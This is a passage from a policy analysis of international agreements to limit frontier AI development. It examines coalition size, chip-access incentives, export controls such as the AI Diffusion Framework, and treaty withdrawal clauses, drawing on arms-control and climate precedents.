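0.98^(10 × 10) ≈ 0.13

If each party independently has a 2% chance of leaving each year, the probability that all of them remain for ten years is about 0.67 for two parties and 0.36 for five. For ten parties to have a 90% chance of remaining together that long, each party's yearly chance of leaving would have to be about 0.1%.

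The 2% is illustrative and isn't based on data about actual withdrawals. Exits are also unlikely to be independent. If all the risk came from a shock that would drive everyone out at once, such as a war between major powers, the chance of lasting ten years would be 82% for any number of parties. One state's exit can also encourage others to follow, but if a single defector is enough to cause the harm, later exits add little harm.

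### A small founding group or a wide membership

If a single defector could cause a harm, the calculation should count only the parties capable of causing it. Most states cannot build a frontier system, so if they left, they would not undo anyone else's restraint. Belfield argued in 2024 that international governance of frontier AI could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. He expected the largest training runs of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, which no start-up, university or open-source group could raise. Since most frontier companies are American or Chinese, the number of states that matter may be even smaller.

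His count covers companies at the frontier, but a system can remain dangerous after the frontier has moved past it. With better chips and algorithms, fifty companies may be able to build in a few years what five can build today. If the cost of building a given system halved every year, one that cost $1 billion today would cost about $31 million after five years. An agreement that banned a fixed level of capability would therefore need more parties over time. If negotiators instead kept raising the limit to match the frontier, a few parties would be enough, but many more developers could then build what only the leaders can build now.

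Buchanan and Tullock argue that a group should expand as long as the harm outsiders cause it is greater than the extra cost of including them in its decisions. By this rule, an agreement that includes either the United States or China should almost certainly include both. If one defector can undo everyone's restraint, a capable state outside the agreement is as dangerous as one that has left it. The 13% figure is therefore a reason to keep the number of capable states small, for example by controlling chip sales, but not a reason to exclude a capable state from the agreement, even an unreliable one.

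The rule also favors including some states that have no frontier companies. A state with cheap electricity and access to chips could host data centers that members restrict at home, so its membership would reduce leakage. Many other states would make bargaining harder without making anyone much safer. The founders could settle the text among themselves and let those states join later, without a veto over its terms.

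Late members and outsiders would bear the losses from that arrangement. A few states would decide for everyone, and Buchanan and Tullock expect people to lose most from others' decisions when only a few decide. Governments without a say might suspect the founders of using safety rules to protect their own lead and look for chips elsewhere. Benefits reserved for members could make joining more attractive, but the founders would have to pay for them.

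Kolstad (2014) offers some support for starting with large states. In his model of environmental agreements, a country's size does not affect its incentive to join, but it does affect how much pollution the coalition prevents. A few large countries can therefore prevent as much pollution as many small ones, with far fewer pairs of countries to reconcile. The comparison with AI works best for harms that add up across countries. Where one defector is enough to cause the harm, even a founding group that controls most of the world's compute remains exposed to any capable state it leaves out.

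An agreement between only the United States and China would also let other states catch up sooner, especially if it tightly limited the two countries' own development. They would then have to bring any state that caught up into the agreement or cut off its supply of chips. If they could not agree on which to do, each would have a new reason to leave.

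## Benefits reserved for members, such as chips, models and markets

Members of an agreement can deny chips, advanced models and access to their markets to a state that stays out or leaves. This makes being outside the agreement worse, so these benefits can give a state a reason to join that shared safety does not.

James Buchanan worked out the economics of such benefits in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), three years after his book with Tullock. He studied goods that a group can share and fence off, such as a swimming pool. Each new member reduces what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded. Suppose a pool costs 100 a year to run, and crowding bothers each member by an amount equal to the number of members. With n members, the cost to each is

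100/n + n

This is lowest, at 20, with ten members. They would turn away an eleventh who offered to pay a full share.

The founders of an AI agreement would exclude states from its benefits to make them want to join, whereas a swimming club excludes people because it is full. But when chip factories cannot meet demand, each chip sold to a new member is one that an existing member cannot buy, so existing members may want fewer states in the agreement than safety requires.

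### How large the benefit must be

In the ten-state example of the previous section, each state gets 7.5 if all ten hold back, and a state that leaves while the other nine continue gets 9. Suppose each member also receives a benefit worth e, which it would lose by leaving. It then stays if

7.5 + e ≥ 9

so e must be at least 1.5. In Barrett's notation this is c − b, the cost of a state's own restraint (2.5) minus what that restraint brings the state itself (1). The number of members does not appear in the condition. A large enough benefit therefore works on the tenth state as well as on the second, and Barrett's limit of three members disappears.

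Members could give each other new benefits, which would cost 15 in total if each of the ten benefits cost as much to provide as it was worth. Or they could threaten to withhold from non-members something that states already have, such as the right to buy American chips. If the threat persuades every state to join, members don't have to carry it out, so it can cost much less than a side payment.

A rival supplier weakens the threat. If it offers leavers half of the benefit, a leaver gets 9 + e/2, and e has to be at least 3. If it can replace a share s of the benefit, the condition becomes

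e ≥ (c − b)/(1 − s)

The table gives the smallest benefit that keeps all ten states in.

| Cost of restraint (c) | No rival supplier | Rival replaces half | Rival replaces three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
| 9.5 | 8.5 | 17 | 34 |

Deep agreements are therefore the most vulnerable to competition. If the cost is 5.5 and a rival can replace three quarters of the benefit, members would need to offer benefits worth 18, although restraint by all states is worth only 10 to each.

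Some benefits, such as access to members' markets, are worth little when few states have joined. Suppose market access is worth 0.25 for each other member. A state then gains from joining only when at least six others are in, which makes access worth 1.5. Both an empty club and a full one would be stable, so the founders would have to attract the first members in some other way. A club based on chips may avoid this problem, since a few states control the supply.

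### Trade penalties in climate and ozone agreements

William Nordhaus tested a club of this kind for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members in his model agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them, because the tariff is meant to penalize staying out. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with tariffs from zero to 10%.

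Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions did very little. At the lower carbon prices, a small tariff brought in all or nearly all regions. At $50, this took a tariff of about 5%, and at $100 participation stayed low even with a tariff of 10%. As in the ten-state example, a deeper agreement required a larger penalty.

A modest tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, because some foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. Members therefore have a reason to carry out a threat to impose one. A ban on chip sales lacks this advantage because domestic companies lose revenue.

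Nordhaus's results come from a simulation that assumes outsiders do not retaliate. He proposed changing trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. The results support the claim that a modest penalty can sustain a large coalition when members can observe each other's policies and keep enforcing the penalty. They do not show how large a penalty would keep a state from building a decisive weapon or trying to win a race in AI.

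The Montreal Protocol is a working treaty that restricts trade with non-parties. From 1990, Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 it required them to ban exports to non-parties as well. The parties later extended the import ban to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They also considered extending it to products made with the chemicals but not containing them, but decided that this was impractical. A non-party that could show it was meeting the treaty's limits could escape the restrictions, so the penalty fell on states that did not comply rather than on every state that had not signed.

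Every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009, but the membership record alone doesn't show how much the treaty's ban on trade with non-members contributed. The treaty also gave poorer countries extra time to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Companies were developing substitutes over the same years, and Barrett thought industrial countries had wanted to ban the ozone-depleting chemicals anyway. The substitutes also made the chemicals easier to give up, because countries could still have refrigerators. A country that gives up large training runs has no replacement for the AI systems they would have produced.

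### Proposals built on access to chips

The most demanding AI proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members could keep using existing AI, but they could not use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a system and would need approval for any training run above 10^22. The coalition could attract reluctant states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Outsiders would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. If these failed, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to disrupt a dangerous project.

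In this plan, refusing chips to outsiders gives them a reason to join and slows down those that don't. Slowing them matters because Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A tariff would slow an outsider less, because the outsider could pay it and keep building.

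The threat of losing access to chips cannot keep both the United States and China in the agreement, however. The coalition could cut off China as long as China's own chips remain inferior. Cutting off the United States would be much harder, because its companies design most of the best chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in production, but all four depend on American protection or partnership. The United States would need another reason to stay, such as fear of a renewed race.

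Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that is less demanding of members and would reserve advanced chips for states with certified regulation. It follows Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that comply with international safeguards. A state that failed certification could reform and apply again. Belfield expects supplier states to take part because they wouldn't want to equip a "compute haven" that undercut their own rules, as a tax haven undercuts other countries' taxes.

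The United States came closer than any other country to putting such a system into practice. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, eighteen close allies and chip-producing partners could import advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most other countries could each import up to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027.

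A company from a middle-tier country could apply for permission to deploy up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it met strict security requirements and reduced its dependence on Chinese suppliers. American companies could deploy chips abroad under a general permit, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Because the caps were based on computing power, they allowed fewer chips as chips improved. An allowance of 50,000 H100s would have covered only about 13,000 of the newer GB300s.

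The framework's stated aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which limited its power as an inducement. Belfield's scheme would give chips to states that regulate well. Under the framework, however, a middle-tier state could meet every American requirement and still remain behind, so the prospect of catching up gave it no reason to comply.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework and planned to rescind it, so nobody learned how states would have responded. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the rule stayed in the federal regulations because the department had not taken the formal steps to remove it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the formal rescission to November 19, 2026, when narrower controls replaced the rule.

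A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research institute, draws on some of the same logic. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) recommend a loose network of democracies whose members would get preferential access to American chips and faster approval for investments in each other's data centers. They cite the framework's tiers as one model, but suggest that Washington negotiate a more durable version with its allies. Members might also share standards, for example on data center security. The network's main purpose is to keep most advanced AI in democracies, and it would not cap training. Because members would give up very little, a small benefit is enough to keep them in the network.

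### Where exclusion leaks

The effectiveness of a chip ban depends first on what other chips a state can buy. When the framework appeared, CSIS judged that the Chinese company Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia in chip performance and production. Chinese supply is also limited. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips at 1–4% of America's in 2025 and expected 1–2% in 2026. China would struggle to equip many other countries while its own companies were short of chips.

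The United States has also tried to make the alternative to American chips less attractive. In May 2025, the Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). A state that leaves a chip club could therefore face penalties for buying from the only large rival supplier.

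How much of the benefit of membership a rival supplier can replace depends on what the buyer wants. Inferior chips are a poor substitute for a government that hopes to train a frontier system, but they may meet most of the needs of one that only wants reliable AI for its hospitals and tax office. CSIS warned that middle-tier countries might together build a mid-level set of chips and software, a "Third Way" that did not depend on Washington. Exclusion gives them a reason to do so, and each year of progress would make the threat of exclusion less effective against the next state that considers leaving.

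States outside the agreement could also use old chips. Belfield argues that stockpiling chips is not useful, because a new generation makes the last one uncompetitive within a few years or even months. That argument is stronger for commercial competition than for safety. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could match a training run of 10^24 FLOP with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which their agreement would start monitoring. They propose restricting research to slow this trend, and searching for existing chips as well as tracking new ones, but the limits on research would not bind outsiders.

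Chinese companies have kept part of the benefit by renting chips abroad. The November 2026 rule described in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) covers data centers in any country, not only the five that now need licenses for all shipments. Suppliers need a license if a data center gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s.

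A safety agreement would need a lower limit than that. 750 H100s can complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 39 days if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and the developer uses 40% of that capacity. Scher and colleagues would forbid any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to find projects that a small company could afford.

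Even a single government can have trouble establishing whom its rules exclude. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need a license to buy advanced chips, wherever the companies are located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap may have let some Chinese firms buy chips without a license, though Trump administration officials disputed that the gap had existed. If several governments applied the same rule, they would have more chances to interpret it differently.

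Models are harder to reserve for members than chips. A company can refuse to serve a customer as long as its model runs only on servers it controls. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are both public. These models took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than Scher and colleagues would allow for any new system. A state that refused to join their coalition could keep using both.

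The Diffusion Framework may have encouraged companies to publish their models' weights, because it controlled the weights of advanced models trained on American hardware but exempted those that developers had made public. CSIS thought this would push middle-tier countries toward open models, and so toward China, whose companies publish many of them.

A rival supplier may also form its own club. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, France and the United Arab Emirates are pursuing a joint data center project worth more than $30 billion, and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has argued for coalitions of middle powers. In the ten-state example, if a rival club offers a benefit of 2 and requires no restraint, the first club must offer 3.5 to keep a member. A rival club does harm only if it requires less restraint than the first, since a state that switched to one with the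 same requirement would still be holding back.

### What exclusion costs the members

When a club refuses to sell chips to non-members, the sellers lose revenue. Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Framework as soon as the Biden administration announced it. Oracle, an American cloud company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected that investment to exceed the framework's 7% limit. Malaysia stood to lose more than any other country, because its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. A few companies and countries can see exactly how much such a rule costs them, but the safety benefits are spread over everyone, so few people will lobby for it.

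Exclusion can also alienate governments that would otherwise have cooperated. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine, yet the framework left them out of the top tier. The rule that replaced it also excludes some chip designers. According to Holland & Knight, designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval.

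Excluded states can also retaliate, which Nordhaus's model leaves out. China dominates the processing of many critical minerals and could withhold them from countries that withhold chips. Suppose shutting out a leaver costs each of the nine remaining states 2 a year in lost sales and retaliation, and its return would bring each of them 1 a year. If the leaver came back after one year, they would recover their losses in another two. If they expected it to hold out for ten years, recovering their losses would take another twenty, so they would probably resume sales well before the ten years were up. Members may therefore never exclude a large country that can bear exclusion for a long time.

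Members may also hesitate to punish states that help others evade the ban, but the American government has reserved the power to do so. The Vanguard USA reports that, under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. Such restrictions would add a trade penalty like Nordhaus's to a chip ban and would probably provoke more retaliation.

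### The case against a coalition of democracies

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a club with political limits on membership. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that democracies coordinate their regulation, share chips and chip-making technology with trusted partners, and restrict adversaries' access. The essay presents universal participation as a longer-term hope.

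Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the dangers Amodei describes would also reach countries outside the coalition. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances. Inspectors need access to the places where the risk is, including countries that the members distrust. Ryan also argues that states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Developing countries have weak health systems and poorly defended networks, so they are among the most exposed to these dangers, but Ryan says Amodei's essay mentions them only once, as recipients of benefits.

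Both sides of this dispute can cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ryan points out that the treaty and its inspections were meant for rivals as well as friends. Belfield also borrows from the treaty, but concedes that critics have long called it unfair for allowing some states a dangerous capability and denying it to others. He expects countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent a similar division over chips.

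Supporters of a democratic coalition reply that who leads also affects safety. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl, and that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners. The second point is consistent with the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which a leader that is far ahead has no need to give up safety, though the leader's form of government makes no difference in that model. A coalition that tried to widen its lead and failed would still be in a close race, and its rival would have more reason to distrust it than before.

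American export controls already shut China out of the market for advanced chips, and Belfield expects them to last because both parties in Washington support them. An agreement that allowed chip sales to any state with certified regulation would at least give China a way to regain access. Even so, he thinks the first version of the international agency he proposes would probably consist of American allies, without China.

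Leaving China out of the coalition would matter most for a disaster that a single reckless developer could cause, because the coalition would place no limits on one of the two countries most able to build a system that dangerous. The coalition might slow China by withholding chips, but Chinese companies would have no reason to accept inspection if they got nothing in return.

Membership in a group of democracies is also less clearly defined than the name suggests. The United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, ranks with the United States at the top of Carnegie's comparison of places to build data centers, and the comparison recommends that Washington keep working with the Gulf states. The Diffusion Framework put India, Israel and Switzerland in the same tier as Yemen. An excluded government may reasonably conclude that membership depends on its usefulness to the United States.

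A powerful enough club can sustain an agreement that makes all its members worse off, so wide membership would not prove that the excluded had been wrong to complain. Suppose restraint set each of the ten states back by 12 instead of 2.5. If all ten held back, each would end up 2 worse off than if none did. A threat to take away something worth at least 11 would still keep them all in, because no state would gain by leaving alone. Giving states a say in the terms before the threat applies is some protection against such an agreement.

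Ryan would begin with a process in the UN General Assembly on how to verify limits on frontier AI. He would give the most exposed states a central part in setting standards, and give a body that no single coalition controls authority over the most dangerous systems. He acknowledges that this is hard. In 2001, negotiations on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed after a decade of work when the United States rejected the draft. He therefore proposes to start designing inspections early. But his plan offers no benefit that a state would lose by staying out, so it relies on governments, including those with the most advanced AI companies, accepting the body's authority because they helped to create it.

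## What withdrawal clauses permit and how they are designed

Losing chips or market access makes a country worse off outside an agreement. The agreement can also set terms for withdrawal, such as how long a party must wait and which obligations it keeps afterwards. These terms only constrain a government that wants to leave lawfully, because one that doesn't mind being in breach can stop complying at any time.

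### The law when a treaty is silent

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a party may leave in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, if a treaty has no provision for leaving, a party cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. In either case, the party must give 12 months' notice.

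The drafters of Article 56 could not agree on which treaties, by their nature, allow states to leave without an exit clause. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, describes two lists that the British lawyer Humphrey Waldock proposed to the UN's International Law Commission in 1963. States could leave treaties on trade, alliances or technical cooperation, but disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The commission split over the lists and compromised on the article's vague wording. An agreement to exchange test results on AI models looks like technical cooperation, while a cap on training runs is closer to disarmament. If an agreement did both and had no exit clause, its parties could disagree about whether a state had left.

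In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could withdraw from it. The UN Secretary-General held that North Korea needed the consent of every other party, and Denmark formally refused. North Korea seems to have accepted this, since it submitted an overdue report under the covenant in 2000. It would probably have been less willing to stay if the covenant had required it to shut down a weapons program.

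Article 62 lets a party leave when circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that this could apply if a state outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. However, people who design AI agreements already worry about this risk, so a party could hardly claim that it had not foreseen it. Negotiators who want it to count as a reason for leaving should write it into the text.

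Another reason not to rely on the defaults is that they may not bind the United States, which signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. The defaults bind it only if they are also customary law, which Helfer calls an open question.

Most negotiators write their own exit rules. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty register and found exit clauses in 60% of them, though in fewer than half of the security agreements. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal clauses in 70% of a later sample. Only 13 agreements in that sample, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, no limit on their duration and no escape clause (a clause that lets a party set aside an obligation without leaving).

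### Notice periods and minimum stays

Exit clauses most often require 12 or 6 months' notice. Until the notice period ends, the withdrawing state must meet all its obligations, and it remains responsible afterwards for any breach during that time. The other parties can use the period to prepare for the withdrawal. They can also negotiate, because the state may revoke its notice any time before it takes effect.

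*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) cites Koremenos and Nau, among others, for the idea that long notice periods reduce free riding. A state that must wait a year cannot leave the moment it sees an advantage. Koremenos later found that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when they address "enforcement problems", in which each party is tempted to break a deal that all of them want kept. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports this finding and also that treaties tend to have longer minimum stays when they address "commitment problems", in which a government may later want to go back on its own promise. Both findings concern how negotiators write clauses, and neither shows that a long notice period keeps states from leaving.

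Arms control treaties fit the pattern poorly, as the table shows. The temptation to cheat on them can be strong, yet several require only about three months' notice of withdrawal. A government that believes its survival is at stake is probably unwilling to stay bound for another year. Most of the terms in the table come from Finke's survey, which gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, although Article X requires three.

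| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Must the leaver give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 90 days | Yes |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes |
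| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months | Yes |
| Paris Agreement | No fixed term | 12 months, after a minimum stay of 3 years | No |

The Paris Agreement on climate change barred parties from withdrawing during its first three years and required 12 months' notice after that (Huikuri, 2023). President Trump announced on June 1, 2017, that the United States would leave, but the exit did not take effect until November 2020, and the country rejoined 107 days later under a new president. The minimum stay and notice period thus delayed the exit for most of Trump's first term, although his administration dropped many of its predecessor's climate policies long before the withdrawal took effect.

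The Paris Agreement's three-year wait ran from the agreement's entry into force, so it could delay a withdrawal only once. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, leaving took one year. Some treaties avoid this by allowing exit only at fixed intervals. The United States also had a faster way out in 2017. It could have left the agreement's parent treaty, the UN climate convention of 1992, on a year's notice, and a state that leaves the convention counts as having left Paris too.

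### Fixed terms, lasting obligations and collapse

Another way to limit a commitment is to let it expire. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, another chapter of Koremenos's book, the typical agreement has a finite duration, including just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones. When the term ends, a party can leave without justifying itself or accusing anyone.

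The results of renewal have varied. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, after its first 25 years. The United States and Russia extended New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, by five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty has since expired. Finke adds that developers who expected an AI agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing a larger project, and that anyone who wanted it to end would know when to lobby.

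Some obligations continue after a party leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. An AI agreement could require a departing state to continue allowing inspections of chips it obtained as a member, and to keep secret what its inspectors learned about other members' data centers. Foreign investors, who have money at stake, can bring claims under the energy treaty, but only other governments could enforce a continuing duty on chips.

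Negotiators can also decide how many departures will end the agreement for everyone. By default, a treaty with many parties continues after some of them leave. The 1952 Convention on the Political Rights of Women, however, ends if fewer than six remain. A minimum number of parties would work badly for frontier AI, since a hundred states could remain after the only two with leading companies had left. Naming the states whose exit ends the agreement would make more sense. An agreement between two parties needs no such clause, because it ends when either withdraws.

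The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, went further by letting any party end it for every member with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

A clause like this puts into law the threat Chander and Tulkens rely on, that everyone's restraint ends if one important state leaves, but it doesn't make the threat much more believable. If the remaining members still gained from restraint, they could let the old agreement lapse and sign an identical one among themselves the next day, and a state thinking of leaving would expect them to.

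### Extraordinary events and North Korea

Most exit clauses let a state leave without giving a reason, but arms control treaties usually require one. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance and describe the events.

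North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, after inspectors had caught it hiding work on plutonium. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, following talks with the United States. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* recounts that North Korea completed its exit in January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also claimed it needed to wait only one more day, because it had served the rest of its notice in 1993.

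Many parties rejected North Korea's claim to have withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some, including the United States, still regard it as bound by the treaty and in violation of it. The dispute has had little practical effect. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions the Security Council imposed in response did not stop the program.

The clause helped in 1993, when its notice period gave diplomats time and a deadline, and North Korea stayed in the treaty for almost ten more years. But it could not prevent a state from breaking the treaty in secret and leaving when others found out, and it did not require North Korea to give up what it had built as a member.

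An AI agreement could define the extraordinary events more narrowly, for example by letting a party leave only if a technical body confirms that someone has completed a training run above the limit. This would make it easier to tell a real grievance from a pretext, and could help the other parties agree on a response. But a government truly afraid of falling behind would leave regardless of what the technical body found.

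### A right to leave without the right to resume

Some designers of AI agreements have tried to close the gap that North Korea used. *Article XV* is the exit clause of a draft treaty that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It includes the usual right to leave after extraordinary events and requires 12 months' notice. During those months, the departing country must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines, or make them permanently unusable.

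The November 2025 version by Scher and colleagues keeps all of this but changes who supervises. The September version gave that task to the treaty's own international agency. In the November version, a technical body shares it with the members of an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, and the council approves who takes control of the chips. Article XV has no special rule for a withdrawal by either of those two states.

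A state gains very little by using the right to withdraw in this draft. Members can run existing AI systems in monitored data centers and train small new ones, while a state that has left keeps no group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Other states may still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes to stop it from developing superintelligence. In return, it escapes routine inspections and the legal ban on certain research. Scher and colleagues write that a state that leaves gives up its right to AI infrastructure, and that their conditions go beyond those they found in past treaties.

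A state that left would therefore be worse off than if it had never joined, because it could have kept its chips by staying out. That deters exit, but it also means governments have to be sure before they sign.

The clause also gives no useful way out to a party that suspects another of cheating. Suppose the United States were convinced that China was hiding a large AI project. To leave lawfully, it would have to dismantle its own data centers while the Chinese project continued. The United States would do better to remain a member and use the draft's provisions for sabotage and strikes against the project, or to start a secret project of its own.

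If the United States or China refused to surrender its chips, the other parties could enforce the clause only by pressuring or using force against a nuclear power. The conditions are therefore much harder on a small state than on the two whose exit would matter most. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures. Each of the two governments could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working. Parties could also put their data centers in other countries, where they could be seized if the party left the agreement. These measures would penalize even a great power for leaving, but a government could also use the switch against a rival that had fully complied.

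### Relaxing, ending and leaving

Finke distinguishes three events that "exit" can refer to. A *relaxation* raises the limit on training compute for all members once some condition holds. A *termination* removes the limits altogether. In an *individual withdrawal*, one state leaves while the limits still apply to the rest. Members relax or end an agreement when they think it has achieved its purpose, whereas a state that withdraws usually leaves before then. Finke argues that the text should make the successful ending more likely and early departure less likely. None of the eight treaty regimes in his survey specifies what would count as success.

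A good test of success is hard to find. A date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a better measure of the danger, but governments could disagree about it indefinitely. Finke therefore proposes an agreement that caps training compute for five years while a new organization works out conditions for relaxing the cap. The members must then approve the conditions. If they cannot, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

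This gives every member an exit after five years without having to cite an extraordinary event. If an extension needs everyone's consent, one state can end the agreement by refusing, and can ask for concessions in return for its vote. Finke mentions letting a smaller group of members decide, which would weaken a single state's leverage. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead continues by default until the members of the Executive Council agree to change it, so the United States or China can block any loosening. A deadlock therefore benefits a government that wants to race under Finke's plan, but benefits one that wants to keep the limits under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

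Within the five years, a member could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke includes this right only because a state outside the agreement might catch up. Otherwise he would leave it out, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is a strange precedent for having no exit clause, since any party could end it without giving a reason.

Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data center for them. The members need to be free of the limit before the data center is finished. He reports that the fastest such construction so far took about four months and that the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site would take 12 months. He adds that four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed,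 which makes it fairly short but not unusual. The comparison can't show that a four-month period suits AI, because a large majority of these agreements have only two parties and many have nothing to do with security.

Even on its own terms, four months is a little too long. Members have to notice the construction and decide what to do before anyone gives notice, so they stay ahead only if

time to notice and decide + notice period ≤ building time

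If the outsider builds in four months, a four-month notice period leaves the members no time for the first step. If it takes 12 months, they have eight months left after the notice period. The 12-month notice period in the draft treaty would leave them no time in either case.

Finke's scenario does not address whether four months is long enough for the remaining members. His limit applies to training runs, not to the number of chips a state may own, so a leaver could already have a data center large enough for a much bigger run and could start one on the day its notice expired. It could also prepare the data and software before telling anyone that it planned to leave.

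Members with similar data centers could give notice themselves. If one did so a month after the leaver, it would be free of the agreement a month later than the leaver, which is a tolerable delay unless a month's lead is decisive. A member that had to build data centers first would need to match the fastest construction on record to be ready when the four-month notice period ends. If building took 12 months, it would start eight months behind. States that cannot build frontier systems at all would have four months to change the leaver's mind, and North Korea changed course three months after giving notice in 1993.

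Four months is therefore defensible for an agreement between two well-equipped rivals, but risky for one whose members have given up the capacity to respond. A longer period would protect those members better but would leave everyone exposed to an outsider that advances quickly. Finke's distinction suggests a way to ease this conflict. An outsider that catches up threatens all the members, so they could raise the limit together and nobody would have to leave. If the agreement let them do that within weeks, it could require much longer notice from a state that wanted to leave alone. The members would still have to agree that the outsider was a threat, and a member that failed to persuade the others would have to wait out the longer notice period.

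## Whether easy withdrawal weakens agreements or makes them possible

A long notice period protects the members who stay, but it may deter governments that would have signed if leaving were easier. Whether an agreement on frontier AI should make withdrawal easy depends on which effect is larger.

### The right to leave as insurance

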